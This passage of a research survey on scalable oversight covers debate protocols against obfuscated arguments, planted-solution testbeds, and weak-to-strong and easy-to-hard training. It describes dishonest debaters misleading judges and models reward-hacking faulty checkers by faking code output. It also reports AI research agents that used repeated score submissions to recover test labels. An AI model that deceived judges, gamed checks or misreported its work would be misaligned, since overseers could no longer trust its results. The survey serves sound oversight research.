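When F is true, both claims hold. When F is false, exactly one fails: the first if P is true, and the second if P is false. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using a new unrelated statement. After five rounds there are 32 final claims. All of them hold if F is true, and exactly one fails if F is false.

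Each unrelated statement can be "the bit of this block is 1", and five rounds require 31 of them. A debater who can solve blocks finds the false statement by solving one block per round, because each bit shows which half of the remaining argument is wrong. A debater who cannot solve any has a 1 in 32 chance of finding it. Adding variables to each block therefore takes the argument from easy to refute to impossible for either debater to refute.

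Blocks with hundreds of variables make the text very long, so products of primes may be more practical. The statement could be "the smaller factor is one more than a multiple of 4", since there is no known quick way to settle this without factoring the product. The primes must be long enough that the debaters can't factor the product with the tools they have, and the experimenter should test this with each new model.

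The experimenter also has to arrange what everyone knows:

- Both debaters learn whether F is true. This stands in for an expert's knowledge that the expert cannot fully explain.
- The judge doesn't know whether F is true and can have a few final statements checked.
- A program checks those statements against the hidden answers and reports only "holds" or "fails". If it also revealed the bits, the judge could trace the false statement within five checks.
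- Half the tasks have a true F. The honest and dishonest arguments then have exactly the same form.

Before using the tasks, the experimenter asks the honest debater to name the false statement. With 32 statements, it should succeed about 3% of the time. A much higher rate means the blocks are too easy or something else reveals which statement is false.

The experimenter can also tell only the dishonest debater where the false statement is. This is a different problem, because that debater can steer the discussion away from the statement. Irving considers such hidden knowledge manageable when the debaters are similar models and one can see the other's reasoning or context, but not when one is much stronger than the other.

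### Trapdoor problems

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) suggests that the opponent could test whether a debater can solve the kind of subproblem its argument depends on. In the example with primes, Alice claims to know that each range contains no factor. Bob multiplies two new primes and asks a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate whether a certain range contains a factor of the product. Bob, who chose the primes, knows the answer. This is a trapdoor problem, one that is hard for everyone except whoever made it.

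If the copy cannot answer, Bob may continue the debate on the new problem, where he can prove Alice wrong. If it does answer, Bob has to pick a step from the original argument as usual. The method works only if Bob can make such problems and Alice cannot tell them from the ones in the debate.

Bob can make solved examples of only some problems. He can do it for 3-SAT by planting a solution. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a number that looks random, and finding an input that produces a given number is hard. Bob can still make a solved example by picking the input first and computing the number. But if the task is always to find an input that produces zero, he can't choose the number and would have to solve the problem like anyone else.

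A reader objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". Alice might really know the factors in the original debate, and a copy's failure to factor a new number would not show whether she does. The reply conceded that the method needs an argument that the two problems are equally difficult, and that nobody had found a way to state this precisely.

The experimenter can supply what the theory lacks, because a single generator makes both kinds of problem at the same setting. Ten questions with balanced answers are enough for a useful test. A debater who solves 99% of such problems gets at least nine right 99.6% of the time, while one who guesses does so 1% of the time. The experimenter could create the situation described in the reader's objection by giving Alice the hidden solutions in half of the debates, and then measure how often the test misleads the judge.

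### The missing dataset

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the kind of dataset AISI requested, with debate questions on which obfuscation succeeds. The closest is the collection by Recchia and colleagues, in which experts marked the errors in long solutions. Since experts found these errors, another expert can probably point them out, so the solutions test whether a critic finds flaws but not what happens when nobody can.

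Irving wrote in 2025, when discussing a later protocol, that AISI hoped to build such datasets because most experiments since 2018 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges and a demanding standard, that a method get the right answer very reliably. Testing instead for a statistically significant improvement over a baseline requires many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

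The logic construction can supply any number of cases, but it is artificial and unlike the way people argue about physics. It can show how a protocol behaves when obfuscation succeeds, but not how often real questions allow obfuscation. Barnes thought the recipe for obfuscation might fail for many real questions.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* removes the need for the honest debater to find the false step. Alice, the prover, splits the problem into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each part is to be true.

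1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". A program draws a "yes" or "no" with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches Alice's answer.
2. Alice states whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
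4. The program draws one combination and works out what it implies for the original claim. On average, Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob receives the opposite amount.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a human judgement of the remaining claim replaces the program's draw.

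Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 20 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 95% probability and adds that exactly one is false. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and says 95% is too low, she gains 0.05 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 0.95 in the other, so her average gain is zero. Bob therefore doesn't have to find the flaw to prevent Alice from benefiting from it.

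However, Bob can say the same about a true claim. In that case all 20 subclaims are true, and Bob is lying when he says that one is false. Alice knows they are all true, but on any one subclaim she can show only that Bob is off by five percentage points, even though he is completely wrong about the whole claim.

The protocol therefore guarantees a reward for honest arguments only if they are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in its subclaims' probabilities change the overall answer's probability by at most ρ × ε. Here errors of 5% change the answer with certainty, so ρ is 20. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice who exposes Bob late in the debate earns back all her earlier losses.

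*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains an earlier version, whose main theorem had an error. That version applied the stability condition to probabilities that depended on the answers to earlier subclaims. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error, and the July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability.

The theorem also bounds how much computation Bob needs relative to Alice, but the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about 10^18 for 20. The proof also constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting the probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for real questions. In a testbed with planted answers, the experimenter has them and could carry out the construction when q is small.

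### Barnes's objection

Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could always avoid being deceived by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it was difficult to accept the honest ones among them. Barnes did not think the protocol solves the original examples. The protocol excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be right.

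The protocol's inventors agree that it rejects some true claims, even when both debaters know they are true. They argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends precisely on many uncertain judgements, and suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for the rest. That may work for arguments whose mathematical parts can be neatly separated out. For other arguments, the objection still applies unless honest debaters can find stable arguments. Barnes acknowledged that the physics debaters might have found one by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

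### A limit on sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes a simpler protocol. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob calculates how sensitive the overall answer is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more, and the debate continues on it. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim.

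Their measure, fractional block sensitivity, is equivalent to the stability condition. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a nonnegative weight, so that every set of errors that would reverse the answer weighs at least 1 in total. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. Bob then picks subclaims in proportion to their weights and finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

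For example, Alice claims that 66 of 99 studies support a conclusion, so the majority favours it. If the majority is against it, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false, so checking one of them at random finds a false claim at least 26% of the time, and ρ is about 4. If Alice claims only 50 supporting studies, a single false claim is enough to make her conclusion about the majority wrong, and ρ is 50.

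The same calculation shows which of the combining rules suit this protocol:

| Combining rule and Alice's claimed bits | Sensitivity ρ | Chance that one check finds a false bit, if the answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of 20 bits | 20 | at least 5% |
| "And" of 20 bits, all claimed to be 1 | 20 | at least 5% |
| "And" of 20 bits, one claimed to be 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Majority of 21 bits, split 11 to 10 | 11 | at least 9% |
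| Majority of 21 bits, split 14 to 7 | 3.5 | at least 29% |

Over d rounds, Bob catches a false top-level answer with probability at least ρ^(−d). If ρ is 4 and d is 3, this bound is 1/64, or 1.6%. Catching it with 95% probability takes up to 191 debates, since (63/64)^191 is just under 5%. That is far fewer than the 970,299 final claims that three rounds of 99 subclaims each would produce.

If the human judge is never wrong, an honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss shows that her answer is false. But if the judge made a mistake in 1% of debates, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 191 about 85% of the time. An experimenter would then have to compare the number of losses with the number that judge errors alone would cause.

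The new protocol's guarantee holds for each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate's holds on average. Bob also does not need to know which subclaims are false. But the new protocol covers the same class of arguments, so it does not answer the concern Barnes raised. In the logic construction, each round has two claims that must both hold, which gives a sensitivity of 2. Over five rounds, Bob catches a false answer with probability 1/32, the same as if he picked one of the 32 statements at random.

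Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses only people's judgements and not how they reach them. When every round has a sensitivity of at least 4, a judge with an honest assistant needs at least 58 judgements over three rounds to be right 95% of the time. A better protocol would therefore have to use more information about the problem or about human judgement.

### An attempt to train the debaters

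Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. Both players started from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and debated questions from *QuALITY*. To decide whether the final subclaims were true, a larger model (GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash) took a majority vote over several attempts. The estimator trained on these verdicts after each set of debates, and the prover trained by reinforcement learning after every fifth set.

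Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters also did not improve steadily. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%.

In the paper's measurements, the prover hardly moved away from the original model during training, so it had probably learned very little, including how to exploit the estimator. The abstract instead describes degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or collapse into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can learn. They also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among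 the likely causes, and their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

*QuALITY* has an answer key for the questions but not for the subclaims. With known answers to every subclaim, Guan and Hou could have separated four possible failures:

- **The larger model's verdicts were wrong.** A program could have compared them with the key. This matters because wrong labels hide learning. The estimator's Brier score here is the average squared error of its probabilities, so lower is better. If 20% of the labels were wrong, an estimator that knew every true answer would score 0.20, hardly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.
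- **The prover split claims badly.** In a composed task, a program can check whether the subclaims determine the answer to the claim above.
- **The estimator could not learn.** The experimenter could train it on a fixed set of subclaims with correct labels, before any debate.
- **The prover could not find the estimator's errors.** Knowing the true answers shows which estimate is furthest off, and therefore how often the prover picks it.

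Guan and Hou recommend a similar order for future work. They would start with tasks, including synthetic ones, whose final claims a program can verify, and test obfuscation only once training is stable. They built no tasks with hidden flaws, so their results don't show whether the protocol withstands obfuscated arguments.

The results also do not show that debate training fails in general. Kenton and colleagues improved a much larger model with a simpler form of debate that needs no probabilities for subclaims.

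### Learning as part of the theory

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. Most theory is about who wins a debate when both sides already know how the judge decides. In training, the debaters never see the correct answers and have to work out from the verdicts how the judge decides. Lechner and colleagues also think that AI's advantage over people will come mostly from what it has learned about the world, and less from solving computationally hard problems.

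They model training as a long series of questions and count the wrong answers. In one constructed example, two opposed debaters who each play well by a standard measure can be wrong on half of the questions, however long the training lasts, while debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. In another example, k wrong verdicts from the judge cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, where d is the number the debaters would make with a perfect judge. In ordinary online learning, the extra mistakes grow much more slowly with d.

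These are worst cases that researchers constructed to make a point, and they do not show how language models behave. The result about cooperation is also hard to use for safety, since debate includes an opponent because a model may withhold the truth. The result about judge errors is more useful because an experimenter can test it directly by reversing a known share of verdicts in the block testbed and measuring how much worse the trained debaters become.

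The broader argument reveals a gap in the tasks described above, where the experimenter tells the debaters whether F is true. A more realistic task would let them learn it. The experimenter could use the sign leak from simple planting, which is a defect in ordinary blocks, by letting F be the bit of one simply planted formula with about 27 clauses per variable. At that density, the more common sign is right 90% of the time. Debaters trained on many solved formulas could learn this pattern and would then usually know whether F is true, without being able to prove it or find the false step. The honest debater could explain the pattern to the judge, but a judge who has not seen the solved formulas could not confirm that it works.

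## Testing training on weak labels and on easy problems

Critique and debate aim to help the overseer reach better verdicts. Training could also succeed with mediocre verdicts, if the strong model learns the task itself rather than the overseer's mistakes. Two kinds of experiment test this. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model (the student) learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, some of them wrong, and is then tested on new tasks of the same kind. In easy-to-hard training, every label is correct, but the training tasks are easier than the test tasks.

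Real supervision would often combine wrong labels with a lack of hard examples, because an overseer labels easy tasks well and hard tasks badly. Testing the two problems separately shows which one causes a disappointing result.

### What the performance gap recovered leaves out

The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the strong model's ceiling the student closes. It is negative if the student ends up worse than its supervisor. Students with the same PGR can differ greatly in how much they copy their supervisor. Suppose each task has two possible answers and the supervisor is right on 60% of tasks. An independent student might be wrong on 25% of tasks whether or not the supervisor was right. A copying student might make no mistakes where the supervisor was right but repeat 62.5% of the supervisor's errors. Both students score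 75%, but the independent student agrees with the supervisor on 55% of tasks and the copying student on 85%.

PGR also ignores what the student could do before training. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, used a supervisor with 0.6 billion parameters that answered 52.6% of a mix of science and common-sense questions correctly. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 87.0% after training on correct labels, but it scored 79.4% before any training, which is already a PGR of 78%. They therefore measured gains from the untrained student's score, and found that training on ordinary weak labels produced 87% of the gain from training on correct ones. An experimenter should report the supervisor's accuracy and the student's accuracy before training, after training on weak labels and after training on correct labels.

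### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

Burns and colleagues ran the first large set of these experiments in 2023, with models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% even across very wide gaps; often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
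| First move of a chess puzzle | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; up to about 40% or more across small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the replies without the preference labels |

PGR rose with the student's size on the language tasks but fell on chess. It may also fall on block testbeds, because chess puzzles are the closest of the three task types to constructed problems. The confidence method had its largest effect on language tasks with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, where it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, using a small model to train a slightly larger one, which then trained the next, worked better than training in one large step. The same chain helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on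 preferences.

The students copied some of the supervisor's errors. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, although larger students copied fewer errors. Training for too long made the copying worse. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point, as judged by the answer key, gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, but a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop.

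The number of weak labels matters for the same reason. A student that perfectly fitted an unlimited supply of weak labels would reproduce the supervisor, and its PGR would be zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses simple regression models and points out that a student with few labels cannot reproduce its teacher exactly. A block generator can supply any number of labels, so the experimenter should repeat the training with, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. If a high PGR disappears as labels are added, it came from the shortage of labels.

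### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found that the confidence method can also do harm. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the method gave a PGR of 61% on science questions but −11% on yes-or-no reading questions. The paper's own method, which uses a classifier trained on other questions, raised these figures to 65% and 15%.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried to remove the wrong labels before training. They trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label was correct, and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be correct. Trained on these, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 87.1%, as well as it did with correct labels. Across eight pairs of supervisor and student on these questions, training on filtered labels gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on correct ones in five pairs,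 better in one and worse in two.

They report similar success on chess puzzles, which in this setup the students could not solve at all before training. About 95% of the chess labels the filter kept were correct. However, the filter had learned from correct answers to puzzles of the same kind, so this result does not show what would happen if nobody had reliable labels for such puzzles. The filter was also less accurate on a different type of task.

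In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to search for better methods (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). A 4-billion-parameter student was trained with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

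The best method also worked on mathematics and code. Another of the agents' methods worked on mathematics but failed on code. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

The agents also found ways to score well without weak-to-strong training. On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On code, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they used the scores to work out the labels of individual test items.

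A block testbed would be even easier to exploit, because an agent that can run code could replace every weak label with a correct one. The experimenter should check submitted methods for solvers, limit access to the scores, and rerun the finished method on fresh blocks and on an unrelated task.

### Random and systematic errors

A supervisor's accuracy does not determine how much a student can learn from it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. The probability of a systematic error depends on some other property of the question or response, such as the answer's format.

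Suppose every block carries a coloured tag unrelated to its solution, and a quarter of the tags are red. A random supervisor gives the wrong bit for a randomly chosen quarter of the blocks, while a systematic supervisor gives the wrong bit for every red block, so both are 75% accurate.

No rule predicts which of the random supervisor's labels are wrong, so a student that learns a general rule does best by predicting the correct bit. It can approach its ceiling if it has enough labels and cannot memorise them individually. A student trained on the systematic supervisor's labels fits them perfectly if it solves each block and reverses the bit when the tag is red. It then scores 75% on new blocks, which is a PGR of zero, although it can solve them all.

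Burns and colleagues tested both extremes on science questions, using simple classifiers that take a language model's internal features as input. In the first version, each supervisor used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its labels exactly, and students improved little on their supervisors. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to reach the same accuracy, students were far more accurate than the labels they were trained on. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student's accuracy roughly matched that supervisor's accuracy before the flips, so training removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

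They also added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, so that copying it was trivial for full language models. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and with the confidence method it fell from about 80% to 5%.

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove a general version of this for linear students, a class of simple models. Such a student inherits the supervisor's errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. They also show that even unlimited unlabelled examples may not reveal which supervisor is better for a given student. Identifying the better supervisor then requires a few correct labels, which a constructed testbed has.

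### Errors that the student can trigger

In reinforcement learning, a student writes its own answers, so it can also learn to produce wrong ones that a faulty checker accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and trained two small models on the checker's rewards.

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
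|---|---|
| Reverses 20% or 50% of rewards for correct or for incorrect answers, at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to near zero |

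The two keywords had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Models that learned to begin with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, but models that learned to mention Python wrote something that looked like code and made up its output. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome, because a model could begin by causing few false acceptances and learn to cause more.

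The block testbed allows a similar experiment with certificates. The checker could accept any setting that breaks at most one clause, and the experimenter could measure whether the student stops improving once it reliably finds such settings. A second checker could wrongly accept the same share of flawed certificates at random, to separate the effect of the pattern of errors from that of the error rate.

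### Building a weak supervisor for blocks

There are at least three ways to produce weak labels for blocks:

- **A small model.** Its mistakes are natural, but the experimenter does not know in advance what causes them.
- **A solver stopped early.** A local search such as WalkSAT can stop after a fixed number of flips and report the value of x1 in the best setting found so far. If it solves half the blocks and guesses the rest at chance, it is 75% accurate. Its errors fall on blocks that are hard for that kind of search.
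- **A planted rule.** The supervisor knows the answer and reverses it on chosen blocks, such as those with red tags. The experimenter controls both the error rate and how easy the pattern is to notice.

The supervisor should label single blocks or very short tasks, because its parity labels soon become little better than guesses as blocks are added.

*Checking the Checkers* gives a formula for how much random errors weaken the training signal in reinforcement learning. They multiply the signal by J, which is 1 minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate. For parity labels with independent block errors, J is (2p − 1)^k, where p is the accuracy per block and k is the number of blocks. With 20 blocks at 95% accuracy each, J is 0.12. As a rough statistical rule, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/J², so a student would need nearly 70 times as many as with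 correct labels.

To test whether the student copies the supervisor's errors, the experimenter looks at the blocks that the supervisor got wrong. Some of these blocks may simply be hard, so the experimenter compares the student with the strong model trained on correct labels. If the student gets 40% of the blocks wrong and the other model gets 10% wrong, the weak labels probably account for the difference of 30 percentage points.

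When the supervisor's errors follow a planted rule, the experimenter can test more directly whether the student has learned them by changing a block's tag from blue to red without changing its clauses. A student that changes its answer has learned the supervisor's error. Comparing this student with one trained on random errors at the same rate then shows how much the pattern lowered PGR.

### Two conflicting studies of easy-to-hard training

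Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), found that easy examples were often nearly as useful as hard ones for training models to answer hard questions. The gain on hard questions from training on easy data was usually 70% to 100% of the gain from training on hard data, a ratio they call the supervision gap recovered. In one test, Mixtral answered college-level science and mathematics questions after seeing ten solved examples. Its accuracy stayed between 52.8% and 55.3% whether the examples came from third grade, eighth grade, high school or college.

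Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) were much less optimistic in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They sorted each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, trained on one level and tested on the others. Gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank at more distant ones, where the model sometimes did worse than with no training. On MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest level did well on nearby levels, but its performance fell quickly from about the sixth level up.

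| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty measure | Six human measures, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps, and one based on models | Answers from over 4,000 models per dataset |
| Levels | Usually easy, medium and hard | Ten |
| Training | Examples in the prompt, simple classifiers or light fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
| Comparison on hard questions | Untrained model and model trained on hard data | Untrained model |

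Kordi and colleagues estimated difficulty with item response theory, which test designers use to rate exam questions. The theory assigns an ability θ to each model and a difficulty β to each question, and sets the chance of a correct answer to 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))). A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher.

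These scores correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on grade-school mathematics, but at −0.08 on the harder MATH dataset. Kordi and colleagues therefore argue that a set of questions that people consider hard also contains many that are easy for models, which would make easy-to-hard training look better than it is.

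That is plausible, but the studies differ in other ways too. Kordi and colleagues did not measure how much a model gains on a level from training on that same level. On ARC, a set of school science questions, almost no training level helped any test level, which may mean training had little to offer there. Some levels were also very small, with only about 76 questions each in one dataset of 756. The results also overlap, since Hase and colleagues saw signs that easy data helps less when the difficulty gap is large enough. Burns and colleagues found the same in chess, where training on easy puzzles often helped with moderately harder ones but not with the hardest.

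### What constructed difficulty can settle

Constructed problems let the experimenter change the difficulty without changing the subject or the quality of the labels. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic word problems with one to five reasoning steps and tested them on problems with up to 18. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on problems with at least 11 steps rose from 44% to 87% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and from 3% to 27% for one with 1 billion. They also trained models on knights-and-knaves puzzles with three to six characters and tested them on puzzles with seven to ten. Presenting the easy problems first made no consistent difference.

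The training method did matter. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions sometimes left models worse at hard problems than no training did, including on the knights-and-knaves puzzles. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) similarly reports that training on easy instances helped on hard ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning. This may partly explain why Kordi and colleagues, who used only supervised fine-tuning, got a weak result. It can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues succeeded with light forms of supervised fine-tuning.

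Training on easy problems alone can even work better than training on the full range of difficulty. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29.0% of problems at the second-hardest level of MATH after reinforcement learning on the three easiest levels, and 24.9% after training on all five. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the best training difficulty rises with the strength of the model, so results from one model may not hold for another.

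The block testbed could test the effect of distance more directly. The experimenter trains separate students on tasks with 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 blocks and tests each on all five lengths. The student trained on the same length as the test provides the ceiling that Kordi and colleagues lacked. Every student should be trained on the same total number of blocks, since otherwise those with longer tasks also get more training. A second grid keeps the number of blocks fixed and varies the number of variables in each, which separates the effect of longer tasks from the effect of more search.

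Accuracy on longer tasks will fall even if the student's skill carries over perfectly. If its errors are independent, a student that gets the parity of three blocks right 95% of the time gets about 98.3% of single blocks right, and should get the parity of 20 blocks right about 75% of the time. Only a score clearly below 75% would show that the longer task itself causes additional errors.

If students still do worse as the distance grows after this correction, then the distance in difficulty itself hurts performance. If they don't, the decline on ordinary datasets probably has other causes, such as hard questions that cover different topics or have more wrong labels. Neither result would show whether human ratings or model scores better measure the difficulty of ordinary questions.

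Blocks may also make easy-to-hard training look too reliable. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested easy-to-hard training and methods that use no labels. They warn that standard datasets have balanced answers, contain only questions with a definite answer, and lack features that are more salient to a model than the truth. No method performed reliably when they changed these properties. In one test, each problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt described a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random.

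The standard blocks have all three convenient properties, but the generator can remove them. It can print an endorsement next to a random bit, make one answer much more common in training, or include blocks with two solutions that disagree about x1, so that the right response is that x1 is undetermined.

### Whether pretraining already contains the skill

A student model may do well because its pretraining data included similar problems with correct answers. Burns and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness of their language experiments, since their models' pretraining data almost certainly included simple science questions like those in the tests. A future model's training text may contain no examples of its superhuman skills, and weak labels may be less able to bring those skills out.

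They tested this with image models that had learned from unlabelled pictures. The supervisor, an older network, AlexNet, classified 56.6% of images correctly. The better of two students reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%. Training on weak labels can therefore draw on knowledge that a model acquired without seeing any correct labels, at least for recognising images.

New blocks only partly answer the objection. *SLR* (2025), which generates logic tasks automatically, notes that such tasks overlap negligibly with existing data. This rules out memorised answers, but the model has still read about logic puzzles and how to solve them.

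An experimenter can also invent the rules. Three true/false values have eight combinations, and a clause's rule determines which are allowed, so there are 256 possible rules. The generator can pick an unfamiliar one and give it a made-up name. It must then repeat the checks for unique solutions and leaks, because the balanced weights work only for ordinary clauses.

However, weak-to-strong training is supposed to bring out a skill that the strong model already has. If the rule is completely new to the student, a low PGR may only mean that there was nothing to bring out. The experimenter should therefore teach the skill first, without the labels used in the test:

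1. The strong model learns by reinforcement learning to find settings that satisfy the invented clauses, with a program checking each one.
2. The weak supervisor labels new blocks "A" or "B" according to the value it believes x1 has. Nobody tells the student what the letters mean.
3. The student trains on these labels, and the experimenter tests it on fresh blocks.

Before step 3 the student can only guess, so any improvement must come from the weak labels. The student has the skill it needs but has never seen the question with a correct answer.

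*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) already controls what a model has seen in this way, using puzzles about which floor each person lives on. The researchers put worked solutions with certain reasoning patterns into a late stage of pretraining, and introduced further combinations of the same steps only during reinforcement learning.

Invented rules do not remove general skills such as reading instructions or trying one possibility after another. Pretraining a model only on blocks would remove most of these skills, but we would learn less about language models.

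Pretraining could make today's results too optimistic in another way. Language models are trained on a lot of human writing, so a future model may be very good at predicting human mistakes, whereas current students have had little practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. Experimenters can provide that practice by adding thousands of the supervisor's answers, labelled with its name, to the student's earlier training. If PGR then falls, experiments without this step underestimate how readily a student copies the mistakes of a supervisor whose answers it has learned to predict.

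## How far the results carry over to real tasks

A model writes a long report for a city official who has to decide whether to build a tram line, with passenger forecasts, cost estimates and claims about what residents want. Nobody has an answer key for the report, so good results on blocks help the official only if they carry over to tasks like this one. Kenton and colleagues relied on a similar transfer when they trained models by debate on mathematics problems, which stood in for tasks without known answers, such as summarising long documents, open-ended research and weighing one value against another.

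### The case against constructed tasks

In the tram report, the passenger forecast depends on the route, the route depends on the budget, and someone has to work out which questions matter before anyone can check them one by one. The composed problems, by contrast, come already divided into blocks, and the tasks on which Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification were also divided in advance. An experimenter can remove the division by having the generator mix the clauses of all 20 blocks into one list, renumber the 400 variables at random, and name only the 20 variables whose values make up the parity. The debaters then have to find out which clauses belong together. The problem is otherwise the same, so any drop in the judge's accuracy comes from losing the division.

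Real questions also contain vague words. Two officials could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the line is "affordable", whereas a clause either holds or fails. A generator of word puzzles can add a known amount of vagueness by giving some clues two readings, for instance with an "or" that may or may not allow both. A glossary states which reading is correct, and the judge can spend some time consulting it. The experimenter can then count how often a dishonest debater wins by arguing for the other reading. This is hard to count on a naturally vague question, because experts may not agree on when the judge was wrong.

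Questions about values are much harder to build into a testbed, since no generator can plant the answer to whether quieter streets justify higher taxes. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who led the debate experiments on *QuALITY* stories, rejected the argument that debate would cover such questions anyway, with a truthful model telling us the right thing to do. People can ask for something other than what they want, and careful thought can change what they want. An overseer who sees only the request cannot reward a model for doing what people want, or would want after careful thought, when that differs from what they asked for.

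Michael suggested an experiment in which a person starts with a naive request, works with a model to understand and restate it, and then judges whether the new version is better. The experiment would need rules against manipulating the person into preferring the new version. Blocks can't replace this experiment. A generator could invent a resident with fixed preferences and test whether a model infers them from the resident's choices, but it couldn't test whether a real resident would keep those preferences on reflection.

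An experienced planner may distrust a forecast because similar ones have usually been too high, without being able to explain the reasons step by step. Ordinary blocks contain no such evidence, but the experimenter can add it by using simply planted formulas, which have a sign pattern that debaters can learn but not prove. The experimenter knows exactly how reliable this pattern is, which isn't true of the planner's hunch.

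The errors in a block differ from many natural ones. In particular, no block can contain a faulty argument for a correct verdict, which is the kind of flaw that models named least often in the tests by Recchia and colleagues. Comparing planted errors with a model's own mistakes on blocks cannot show whether results carry over to such flaws, because neither includes them.

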